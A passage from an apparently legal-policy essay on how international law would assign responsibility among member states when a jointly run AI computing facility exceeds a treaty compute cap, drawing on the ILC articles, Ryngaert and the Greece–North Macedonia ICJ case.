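The articles also have limited authority. They are not a treaty, and the commission warns that they do not necessarily carry the same weight as its articles on states, because less practice supports them. According to the International Law Commission's online guide, the General Assembly took note of them in 2011, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023 without turning them into a convention. The UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of international organizations* page lists the subject again on the provisional agenda for the 2026 session.

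Finding a court would be another obstacle. Ryngaert (2015), in *The Responsibility of Member States of International Organizations*, notes that international courts normally have no jurisdiction over organisations, and that immunity usually protects them in national courts. A claimant could sue a member state instead. But under the International Court of Justice's Monetary Gold principle, a court can't decide a case if the legal interests of an absent party are the very subject of the dispute. A member could argue that any ruling on the overrun would really be a ruling on the facility. Ryngaert thinks courts should read the principle narrowly, and when he wrote, the principle had not blocked a decision on member responsibility.

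A treaty could avoid most of this uncertainty by giving each member duties of its own. Greece, for example, had promised not to object to what is now North Macedonia joining international organisations, but then objected to its joining NATO. In 2011 the International Court of Justice held Greece responsible for its own conduct, without having to decide how far the objection had caused NATO's decision. Members of a computing facility could similarly promise never to vote for, request or pay for training above the allowance. That would cover deliberate overruns, but to cover accidental ones, members would have to agree in advance that the excess comes out of their quotas.

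The fallback rule should be in the cap treaty, where a state that has a quota but no share in the facility can invoke it. According to the commission's commentary, members may bind themselves only towards the organisation, as an internal matter, and an outsider can't rely on such a commitment.

Ryngaert warns against holding an organisation's members responsible too readily. They may not have been able to prevent the wrongful act, and fear of liability could lead them to interfere in the organisation's daily work or withhold their support. The US delegation at Kyoto had a similar worry about peacekeeping. This worry is a good reason not to blame C for a run that A pushed through over C's objections, but a weaker reason to exempt the members from responsibility altogether, because a cap on the facility's compute only works if someone interferes before the facility exceeds it.
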